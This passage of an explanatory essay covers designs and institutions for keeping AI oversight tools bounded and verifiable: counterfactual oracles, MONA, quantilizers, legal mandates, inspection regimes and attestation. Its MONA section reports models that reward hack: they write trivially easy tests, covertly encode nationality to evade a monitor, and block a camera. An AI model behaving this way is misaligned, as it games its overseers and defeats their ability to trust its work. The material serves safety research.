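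The third worry is that a model may contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". A model trained on human text might report what a person would believe about a forged log, even if part of the network had detected the forgery.

Separating claims from facts helps here because a user can ask whether the log is accurate instead of what an inspector would say about it. The Explainer must also put its reasons into sentences, and the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences go into the final answer. An explanation that sounds good but does not support the conclusion should therefore increase the loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solution is only partial, since a network may encode beliefs that no sentence expresses. They argue that such beliefs are dangerous only if they lead to coordinated errors,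 which the theorem again addresses.

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page listed no test of the Scientist AI in November 2026, though it also left out their paper. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. The Scientist AI is still a detailed design whose most important assumptions nobody has tested.

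### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler way to keep an oracle from steering events through its answers. In his counterfactual oracle, a random device occasionally hides an answer from everyone. The oracle receives a reward only on those occasions, based on how well the hidden answer matches what happens. It gains nothing from the effects of answers that people read, so its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

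Suppose the compute checker handles 10,000 cases a year and the device hides 1% of its answers. Inspectors would need to do about 100 full audits a year and compare the results with the hidden answers. The method suits the checker well, because reading the answer can't change whether a finished training run exceeded the cap. It suits warnings less well, because a counterfactual oracle's prediction that a bank will collapse describes a world in which nobody received the warning.

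The protection also depends on the oracle optimizing only its reward for the current question. An oracle that optimized its reward over many years could give answers today that influence people in ways that make next year's hidden cases easier to predict. The Scientist AI avoids this problem by training on past data, so no answers need to be hidden. Neither design rules out a goal that arises inside the network.

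### Approving steps in advance

A system that carries out a task over several steps needs some way to learn which early steps are useful later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the system credit at each step for the rewards that follow. This can teach it reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested an alternative called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval:

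```
ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards from later steps
MONA:              reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step
```

The overseer, a person or another model, judges in advance whether the step looks useful for the rest of the task. The system learns to plan ahead only in ways the overseer finds sensible, and training does not reward it for setting up a trick to use later.

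Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards for each step. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple simulated world.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but trivially easy, and poor programs that passed them | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
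| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

In the loan task, the researchers made nationality predict the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model with ordinary training never triggered it. That model described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

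Another experiment shows why the approval must come before the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed model finish the loan task. The model in training soon learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of its summaries, and the reward hacking returned. Optimising only one step ahead did not prevent this once the reward included information about consequences. This is the best experimental support here for the idea behind consequence invariance, although it comes from a different design and a two-step task.

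MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. A model could also mislead the overseer about how useful a step is. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go with the help of a move that baffled experts, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Losing such strategies would be serious in scientific research but would matter little for an agent that cancels airline tickets.

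### Limiting how hard a system pursues its goal

The designs described so far change what a system is rewarded for. A quantilizer instead keeps an imperfect goal but does not maximize it. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), introduced Jessica Taylor's work on the idea. Its example is an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the AI looks for the most profitable plan, it may well choose one that causes a crash.

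A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans human traders would make. It ranks the plans by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero, it turns into a maximiser, which always takes the best-scoring plan.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property on which the safety guarantee depends. A quantilizer chooses any plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. It follows, for any cost that is never negative, that:

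```
expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution
```

Suppose one in 100,000 of the human traders' plans would cause a crash costing $10 billion. The expected cost is then $100,000 per plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise this to at most $1 million, whereas a maximiser might choose a plan that causes a crash every time, costing $10 billion per plan. The quantilizer's limit holds even if its designers never thought of crashes.

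The limit weakens quickly as q falls. At q = 0.00001, the quantilizer could also choose the crash every time. Repetition weakens the limit too. If a system quantilizes ten successive steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of steps can become up to 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Carey also shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the goal may greatly overrate a plan, but that either imitation or maximising has a better guarantee when the goal may greatly underrate plans instead.

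*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses rewards that are sometimes false. If at most 0.1% of the situations an agent can choose have a false reward, a suitable quantilizer loses at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds in a simplified world where the agent can stay in any situation and enough situations are truly good.

Carey trained systems on three computer games with deliberately flawed goals, and the results were mixed. In one game, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its reward depended on how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which they had a theoretical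 guarantee.

The choice of base distribution matters as much as q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends a result about maximisers to quantilizers whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. For most possible goals, such a quantilizer is at least as likely to choose from a larger group of outcomes as from a comparable smaller one. Since power makes more outcomes possible, the quantilizer may tend to seek it. Human behaviour is a safer base, but using it is a problem for a general overseer, which is meant to deal with dangers that people have never faced.

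### Training the compute checker

The checker makes no plans, so quantilizers and MONA would add little to it. Consequence invariance matters more, and the weak point is how the developers obtain correct answers for training.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training runs exceed the cap and the checker misses half of them. If inspectors investigate only the runs it reports as "over limit", they will record its wrong answers about the other 25 as correct. A new version trained on those records would learn that such runs are acceptable. The checker's answers would then have affected the new version's training, even though they could not change what happened in the data centres.

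Inspectors can break this loop by auditing a random sample of runs without seeing the checker's answers. An audit of 100 runs would uncover two or three of the missed violations on average. The developers would finalize the set of audited cases before training begins and score the checker only on how well its probabilities match the audit results.

The model could then output a probability, and an ordinary program could convert it into one of the three answers. For example, the program might return "over limit" above 95%, "within limit" below 5% and "unclear" in between. The countries, rather than the model, would weigh false accusations against missed violations when they chose the thresholds. They could change the thresholds later without retraining the model.

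The Scientist AI's guardrail, which blocks harmful answers, would be out of place here. An answer of "over limit" might start a dispute between governments, so the guardrail could withhold it, and the checker would then fail to report the violations that mattered most.

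## Limits set by law and institutions

The countries that choose the compute checker's thresholds could give it a second task. Its output filter, missing abilities and neutral training would not stop them, because they control all three and can order a new version. Preventing this requires rules about who may change the system, and people with the means and a reason to enforce those rules.

A written mandate can state an aim, such as preventing dangerous AI development, and let the operator choose the means, or it can list the operator's powers and withhold all others. An operator who wants to read engineers' emails only has to argue that they might reveal something dangerous if the mandate states an aim, but needs a specific power to read emails if the mandate is a list. The mandate Goertzel proposed for his "AI Nanny" consisted mostly of aims.

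A list does little good if the operator can amend it, if nobody would notice a breach, or if a breach has no consequences. Existing laws that hold an organisation or a product to a stated purpose differ a good deal on these points.

### Stated purposes for data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contains a rule called purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with them.

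Biega and Finck argue in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* that a company can usually meet the first requirement by wording its purpose more specifically. European regulators' guidance rejects "improving user experience" as too vague, and in 2014 the Dutch data protection authority issued a cease-and-desist order against Google because "the provision of the Google service" was not specific enough. But a streaming service that gives its purpose as "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely comply without changing anything it does.

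The ban on incompatible uses has more force. A shop that collects an address for billing can't use it to recommend products by location. Under Article 6(4), organisations deciding whether a new use is compatible must consider how closely it relates to the original purpose, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and safeguards such as encryption. Research and statistics generally count as compatible.

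An organisation can skip the test if the person consents, or if a national or EU law authorises the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to serve an aim such as national security or crime prevention. A parliament can therefore widen the purpose by passing a law, which a company cannot do on its own. For an AI inspector, this legal exception matters more than the rule, because governments are the most likely to want its records for something else.

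Biega and Finck also consider how a computer scientist might define compatibility. If an outdoor shop's data on hiking gear also improve its recommendations for hiking clothes, the two uses might count as compatible because performance on one correlates with performance on the other. The same test would give the compute checker's operator far too much freedom. Records that reveal the size of a training run also help to predict a company's next product, so the test might allow the operator to use them for commercial espionage.

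Breaches are hard to notice because, as Biega and Finck find, outsiders have virtually no way to check whether a company's stated purposes match what it does. When a regulator finds a breach, it can fine the organisation or order it to stop. In 2020 the Spanish authority fined a bank that kept processing customer data for sixteen years after the business relationship ended.

The GDPR protects only data about people, and most data-centre records describe machines, so the countries would have to write their own version into the treaty. They could leave out the exception for other laws.

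### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to products. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or perform safety functions in machinery. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The company that supplies the system provides these descriptions, so here too the regulated company defines the system's purpose.

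According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote them. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost everything, the system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses. Providers classify their own systems, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the EU's AI Act means.

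A "substantial modification" is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, though nobody has to repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

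Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. That is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether it would be one if the department only lowered the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which would change who gets interviews but not the code. Similarly, the countries could lower the probability at which the compute checker returns "over limit" from 95% to 60%, and it would flag more companies without any change to the model.

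A change to one system can also affect another that uses its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system's estimate of surgical risk to set the alarm thresholds of a second system on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under a plan that the original assessment covered, so the update does not count as a substantial modification, but the alarms may still become less reliable. The software that prepares data-centre records could affect the compute checker in the same way, and an assessment of the checker alone would miss this.

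Changes to a system can also be hard to notice. A customer who modifies a system seems to have no direct duty to tell the original provider, and a company that sells access over the internet may be unable to see what its customers do. Small updates can add up to a large change even though none is substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically reassess the accumulated changes, at some cost to the companies.

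The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in a separate chapter, according to their capabilities. A chatbot built on one usually has no original assessment to compare a later change against. A company that turns the chatbot into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company has changed the intended purpose if it gives all its employees a general assistant and the personnel department gradually starts using it to compare candidates. An agent might also take on a high-risk task while pursuing a broader goal, without anyone having decided that it should. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, reports that the Commission's draft would cover part of this gap by including agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

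If the compute checker ran on a general-purpose model, its operator would need an assessment of the whole system, including the filter. Without that assessment, nobody could say what counted as a change.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Most of this has not yet been tested in a real case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The high-risk requirements will now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

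The Omnibus also made the provider's intentions more important in the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under the amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a component still qualifies, whatever its intended purpose, if its failure would endanger people or property.

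A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 goes further in that direction. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break it without intending such output, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. A treaty could borrow this approach and forbid the countries from running any version of the checker that could foreseeably identify individual engineers, whatever its stated purpose.

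The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list through a delegated act, which amends part of a law without a full legislative procedure. It can remove uses the same way, but under stricter conditions.

Independent assessors examine some high-risk systems, national authorities police the market, and the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Regulators may first respond to a suspected problem by asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents.

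### Changes approved in advance

Fully assessing every update would be slow, and might discourage an operator from fixing known errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes when they first apply to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that significant changes outside a plan generally need a new application. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after release.

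A plan for the compute checker might let its operator add new chip types and record formats if the updated version got at most 10 of 1,000 audited cases wrong. The operator would not have the answers to those cases. The plan would not cover a new model with a search tool. This arrangement resembles Progent, the software that lets an agent's permissions shrink automatically but requires approval before they grow.

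Whoever drafts the plan has an incentive to draft it broadly. Schnurr makes this point about the AI Act, under which a broad initial assessment lets the provider avoid later ones. If the checker's plan listed "improvements in detecting violations" as a permitted change, the operator could connect the checker to almost any source of data.

### Expiry dates and certificates

With an expiry date, a mandate lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, whereas without one it continues until its opponents win a vote to end it. An expiry date works only if renewal is a real decision. To help ensure this, members could require an independent review before each vote and a majority large enough that a few doubtful governments could block renewal.

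When a mandate expires, a developer could schedule a forbidden training run for the gap before the next one begins. The countries could reduce this risk by letting only the checker's mandate expire. The cap on computing power would remain in force, and human inspectors would do the checks until the vote, though more slowly.

Approval can also lapse when something changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates" that work this way. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. There are five levels, which differ in what the user does:

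| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent consults them |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off important actions and resolves problems the agent can't |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

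A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would then run its own tests. One proposed test starts by giving the agent tasks with no help. If it does well enough, it is at level 5. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who approves actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, though a minor update could go through faster.

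A system can have a low level and still be powerful. An agent that controls a power station but waits for someone to click "approve" would probably rank below the compute checker, which consults nobody before it answers. The certificate is useful for bounded systems because it is tied to a fixed list of tools. An operator who added a tool would lose permission to run the system, and nobody would have to prove harm.

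### Who does the inspecting

Arms control offers some evidence about whom states trust to inspect them. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty that bans chemical weapons instead relies on about 100 inspectors from its own organisation in The Hague.

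Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, analysed a database of arms-control agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other under 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects them under 26%, and an existing outside body does so under 21%.

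The obvious reason to use a neutral inspection body is the number of inspectors countries would otherwise need. Two countries need two sets of inspectors to watch each other, but 20 countries would need 380. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Institutional inspectors run only about a fifth of the verification mechanisms, but they account for 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications, which follow up a suspected violation.

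The database records what states agreed to, so it cannot show which arrangement catches more cheating. Several of the bilateral agreements are also American–Soviet nuclear treaties, and the two rivals might have rejected a neutral inspector for reasons unrelated to the number of parties. Still, the pattern suggests that a compute treaty between two countries would probably start with each running its own checker on the other's records. They would need a procedure for cases where one country's checker reported "over limit" and the company's own government disagreed. In a treaty with many members, it would be more natural for a shared institution to run the checker. That would bring back the problem of a shared fault, which members could reduce by having a second model recheck disputed cases.

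Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start by overseeing individual AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. That may be sensible, but their data give it little support because they concern states inspecting other states.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation whose inspections would start automatically when computing data looked abnormal, because governments have tended not to request challenge inspections against a country with a powerful protector. Applied to the compute checker, this means an "over limit" result would trigger an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. With the earlier figures of 10 violators and 10 false alarms among 10,000 data centres, inspectors would make 20 visits, half of them to innocent companies. That many false alarms is tolerable if each leads only to a visit, but would not be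 if each led to an automatic power cut.

The proposed organisation would monitor much more than the compute checker does, including power grids, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud services. Its inspectors would also have a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors, who can establish a violation by finding sarin, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An institution that had to judge which capabilities were dangerous would have a broad mandate from the start, whereas a numerical cap gives it something to measure.

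Even a narrow inspectorate would face two practical problems, hiring experts and keeping up with changes in AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers' at $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that can't hire people able to question the checker will end up accepting whatever the checker reports. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold. Approval of each version of the checker should therefore expire sooner than the mandate.

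### Detecting, judging and enforcing

If one organisation detects violations, decides who is guilty and imposes the penalty, a mistake or a bribe at any stage can shut down a data centre. The countries could instead have an inspectorate run the checker, a separate panel weigh the checker's results against other evidence, and member governments impose penalties.

Large AI companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already have to divide responsibilities internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code's four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who own a risk therefore should not be the only ones confirming that they manage it well. But all four groups may work for the same company. An international inspectorate and its panel would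 need separate budgets and different people appointing their members.

Even then, the panel might simply approve every answer from the checker. Members could test for this by occasionally planting a case with a false answer and counting how often the panel caught it.

LawZero relies partly on a governing board to guard against misuse of its Scientist AI, which could, for example, answer a government's questions about protesters. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio says that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". The board is meant to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research, so that the technology does not become "a tool of domination". Goldman reports that its members include Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Mariano-Florentino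 Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Bengio.

A board can refuse a partner or keep a model private, but it has no authority over a government that builds its own version from published papers. LawZero has published the design of the Predictor. The board therefore has the most influence before release. It could, for example, require the guardrail's list of harms to include political repression in every version that LawZero supplies.

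### A mandate for the compute checker

The countries could combine most of these rules in one paragraph:

> (1) The checker determines only whether a training run at a registered data centre exceeded the cap in Annex A. (2) It reads only the fields listed in Annex B, which the inspectorate supplies on a fixed schedule. (3) It returns only "within limit", "over limit" or "unclear". (4) Nobody may use the records or answers for any other purpose, and the inspectorate deletes them after two years. (5) "Over limit" opens an inspection; only the review panel may find a violation, and only member states may impose a penalty. (6) The inspectorate may make the changes listed in Annex C; any other change needs a new outside assessment. (7) Every member state receives a log of all checks and changes within a week, and any three may suspend the checker over an alleged breach of this mandate until the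 panel rules on it. (8) The inspectorate has no power that this mandate does not list. (9) The mandate ends after three years unless two-thirds of member states renew it after an independent review. Amending it or an annex requires the same majority and six months' notice.

The table shows which clause stops each of several likely extensions, and how someone might still get round it.

| Proposed extension | Clause | Way round it |
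|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the trained model is dangerous | 1 | Amend the question |
| Read engineers' emails for signs of forgery | 2 | Add emails to Annex B |
| Attach a written comment to each answer | 3 | Send comments through an unofficial channel |
| Give the records to an intelligence agency | 4 | Copy them secretly, or pass a national law demanding them |
| Cut the power after "over limit" | 5 | Have the panel and governments approve every answer unread |
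| Add a search tool | 6 | Word Annex C vaguely |
| Order the inspectorate to seize chips | 8 | Create a second agency to do it |
| Keep the checker after its purpose has passed | 9 | Treat renewal as routine |

The annexes need as much protection as the main text. If members cut the cap in Annex A to a hundredth of its value, the checker might start checking universities, even though the wording of its question would stay the same. Clause 9 therefore requires the same majority to change an annex as to change the mandate. The clause also slows down useful corrections. If a new training method made the old cap pointless, members would have to wait at least six months to lower it.

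Clause 7 has a similar drawback, because a country breaking the cap could suspend the checker with the help of two allies. Human inspections would continue during the suspension, and the panel could have a deadline for its ruling. Without some power of this kind, a member that noticed a breach by the inspectorate could only complain.

The log would help members notice an extra check or an unapproved update. It would not show whether an employee had photographed the records, and it would be worthless if the inspectorate could falsify it or run software other than the version members had approved.

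## Checking that the approved system is the one running

To confirm that the inspectorate is running the approved version of the compute checker, member states need either evidence from the machine it runs on or a machine of their own.

### Attestation, step by step

Duddu and He use signed evidence, called attestation, to show which program their hardware is running. Attestation relies on a hash, a short string that a public formula calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

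For the compute checker, attestation would work like this:

1. Each member state calculates the hash of the approved program and keeps it.
2. A member that wants to check the machine sends it a fresh random number.
3. The protected part of the processor calculates the hash of the program it has loaded.
4. It signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key stored in the hardware.
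5. The member confirms the signature with the matching public key, then compares the hash and the number with its own.

In symbols, the processor produces:

```
signature = Sign(secret key, [hash of the code, random number])
```

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signature. Without it, the inspectorate could run the approved version on Monday, save the signature and present it again on Friday while running something else.

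The hash has to cover everything that affects the answers, including the model's weights, the prompt, the output filter and the thresholds. If the program loaded its weights from a separate file that the hash didn't cover, someone could swap the model and the signature would still be valid.

Anyone who obtains the secret key can sign for a program that is not running. Members therefore have to trust the chip maker, which could keep copies of the keys or hand them to its government. They also have to trust that nobody has extracted the key from the chip, even though the operator has the machine in its own building. Duddu and He assume that the manufacturer is honest, and their security model excludes attacks through side channels such as power use. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues note that NVIDIA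 does not intend the protection on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A country checking a rival probably would not accept that risk, though a company checking its cloud provider might.

Even a genuine signature only identifies the program. It doesn't show whether the program is any good or whether the records it read were true. It also applies to one moment, so the operator could pass the check and then take its official answers from another machine. To prevent this, the processor could sign each answer together with the hashes of the program and the records. Duddu and He's system similarly produces attestations for individual operations, so that people can verify what it did with their data.

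No signature can prove that a second system is absent. The inspectorate could run the approved checker correctly while an unapproved AI read the same records in the next room. Members would need to control where the records go, which means inspecting cables and doors as well as software.

### Checking without a shared chip

The United States and China might not agree on any chip maker to trust, and inspecting a finished chip would not show that it can be trusted. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding or moving any components. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, therefore proposes a system in which each country relies only on its own computers.

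Suppose one country, the host, owns a data centre and another wants to check how the host uses it. Cankaya's system has five main steps:

1. A glass splitter in the optical cable copies all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips to a device called a network tap.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspecting country. The host keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each part was.
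3. Later, the inspecting country picks some of the hashes at random. The host must produce the matching traffic in a guarded room at its own data centre, with no connection to the outside except a few controlled cables.
4. At least three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the host, the inspecting country and a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They then rerun the computation that supposedly produced it.
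5. The computers compare their results. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

The hashes commit the host to its records before it knows which ones the other country will pick. If the host can't produce matching traffic, it fails the challenge. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different result, the host may have lied about the computation, or something may have broken. Disagreement between the computers also starts an investigation.

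The inspecting country's devices handle the host's secrets, so the host needs to check what they send. A splitter gives the host a copy of every transmission, and the host recalculates the hashes to make sure that the devices send nothing else. The host also retransmits the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. A device could still leak a small amount of information by deliberately giving wrong results. Each such fault can convey one bit, so the countries would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

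Both countries still have to trust the splitters and the parts that let light travel in only one direction. Neither contains programmable logic, and inspectors can examine a glass splitter under a microscope.

Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which both countries may distrust. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer gives these chips the inputs but withholds the result the host claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that result to fake a match.

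The rerun also has to reproduce the original exactly. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result, and different chips add in different orders. For example, if a computer rounded every result above ten to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 10 twice would give 10, but adding the two 0.4s first would give 10.8, which rounds to 11. In a separate paper, Cankaya (2026) predicted the exact outputs of language models on four types of NVIDIA chip by imitating each chip's order of operations in software. The host has to record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled together.

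The guarded room would also solve the inspectorate's original problem. Each country could run its own copy of the approved checker on the same records, and the result "over limit" would leave the room only if the copies agreed. No country would need a signature from another country's chip. A country could block an unwelcome answer by making its copy disagree, but that would draw attention to the case it wanted to hide.

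Cankaya wants the system to do much more than this. He expects that a figure for total computing power would reveal too little about secret AI development, and he proposes evidence that can identify every run of a model. The taps would therefore cover traffic that includes customers' conversations, and the computers in the room could examine old records with new programs. This flexibility is a drawback for a bounded system. The room's trusted computers can be set to run only programs that both countries have signed, and that rule would be the main technical barrier to asking a second question.

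A host might also try to send information around the taps, by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting these channels to below a few kilobits per second is more practical than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model of 128 billion bits would take about four years. But a model's written answers could still get out easily, since that rate carries about 125 characters of text per second. The limit therefore protects much better against theft of a model than against secret use of one.

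### A data centre that rivals guard together

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to create the commitments. One uses the attestation features already on leading AI chips, and the other uses new hardware in the network, similar to Cankaya's taps. Countries could install both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

Either way, the host would later send encrypted records to a mutually verified data centre, which rival countries would build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a neutral state. The centre would run the tests and release only the results. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed, though each might keep the right to wipe the machines in an emergency. Harack and colleagues suggest building several such centres in different countries, so that no single host state could coerce the others.

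Cankaya prefers to keep the records in the host's own building, so they never leave it, even in encrypted form. However, this requires a guarded room at each data centre, and every room is another place where secrets could leak. With a shared centre, only one place has to be guarded, but it is a more valuable target.

Harack and colleagues estimate how long the work would take:

| Task | Estimated time |
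|---|---|
| Design, build and install narrow-purpose verification hardware outside the AI chips | Perhaps as little as several months |
| Add new verification features to the AI chips themselves | Several years |
| Achieve workable verification at a few key data centres in a crash programme | About one year |
| Cover more chips with a more robust system | One to three years |

The first estimate is short because the hardware only does a simple job, such as hashing network traffic. Countries could make the hardware together in an older, less advanced chip factory.

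The one-year estimate is harder to accept. Harack and colleagues themselves say it is not yet clear that anyone can build a mutually verified data centre, and that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state. A small facility with no outside connections would be easier to protect than a commercial one, but the countries would still have to let each other's inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect most verification methods to need years of research, but they also point out that physical inspection can often replace missing technology. Countries would probably depend on visiting inspectors for the first year or two.

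Several parts of these designs already exist, though nobody has assembled them into a complete system.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation on AI chips | Commercial products | Confidence that it withstands states with physical access |
| Network taps | Commercial products, used by stock exchanges and telephone companies | A version whose hashes rival countries' devices cross-check, tested against attack |
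| Filters for hidden signals in network traffic | A research prototype on a reprogrammable switch | A version with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram |
| Exact reruns of AI models | A demonstration on several NVIDIA chips | Software fast enough for routine use |
| A guarded room for secret evidence | Systems for nuclear inspections that reveal only a pass or fail | A room that can rerun large AI models |
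| A mutually verified data centre | Designs | A site, a building and a way to secure it |

### Mathematical proof instead of trusted machines

Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without trusting the machine that did it. The operator first publishes a hash-like commitment to the model's weights. With each answer, the operator supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it from the given input. Checking the proof takes far less work than producing it and does not require the weights.

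Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, describes a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation. The table compares both with zkLLM, an earlier system.

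| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 13 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Length of text | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time per token, on one chip | 0.39 seconds | 0.009 seconds | 0.023 seconds |
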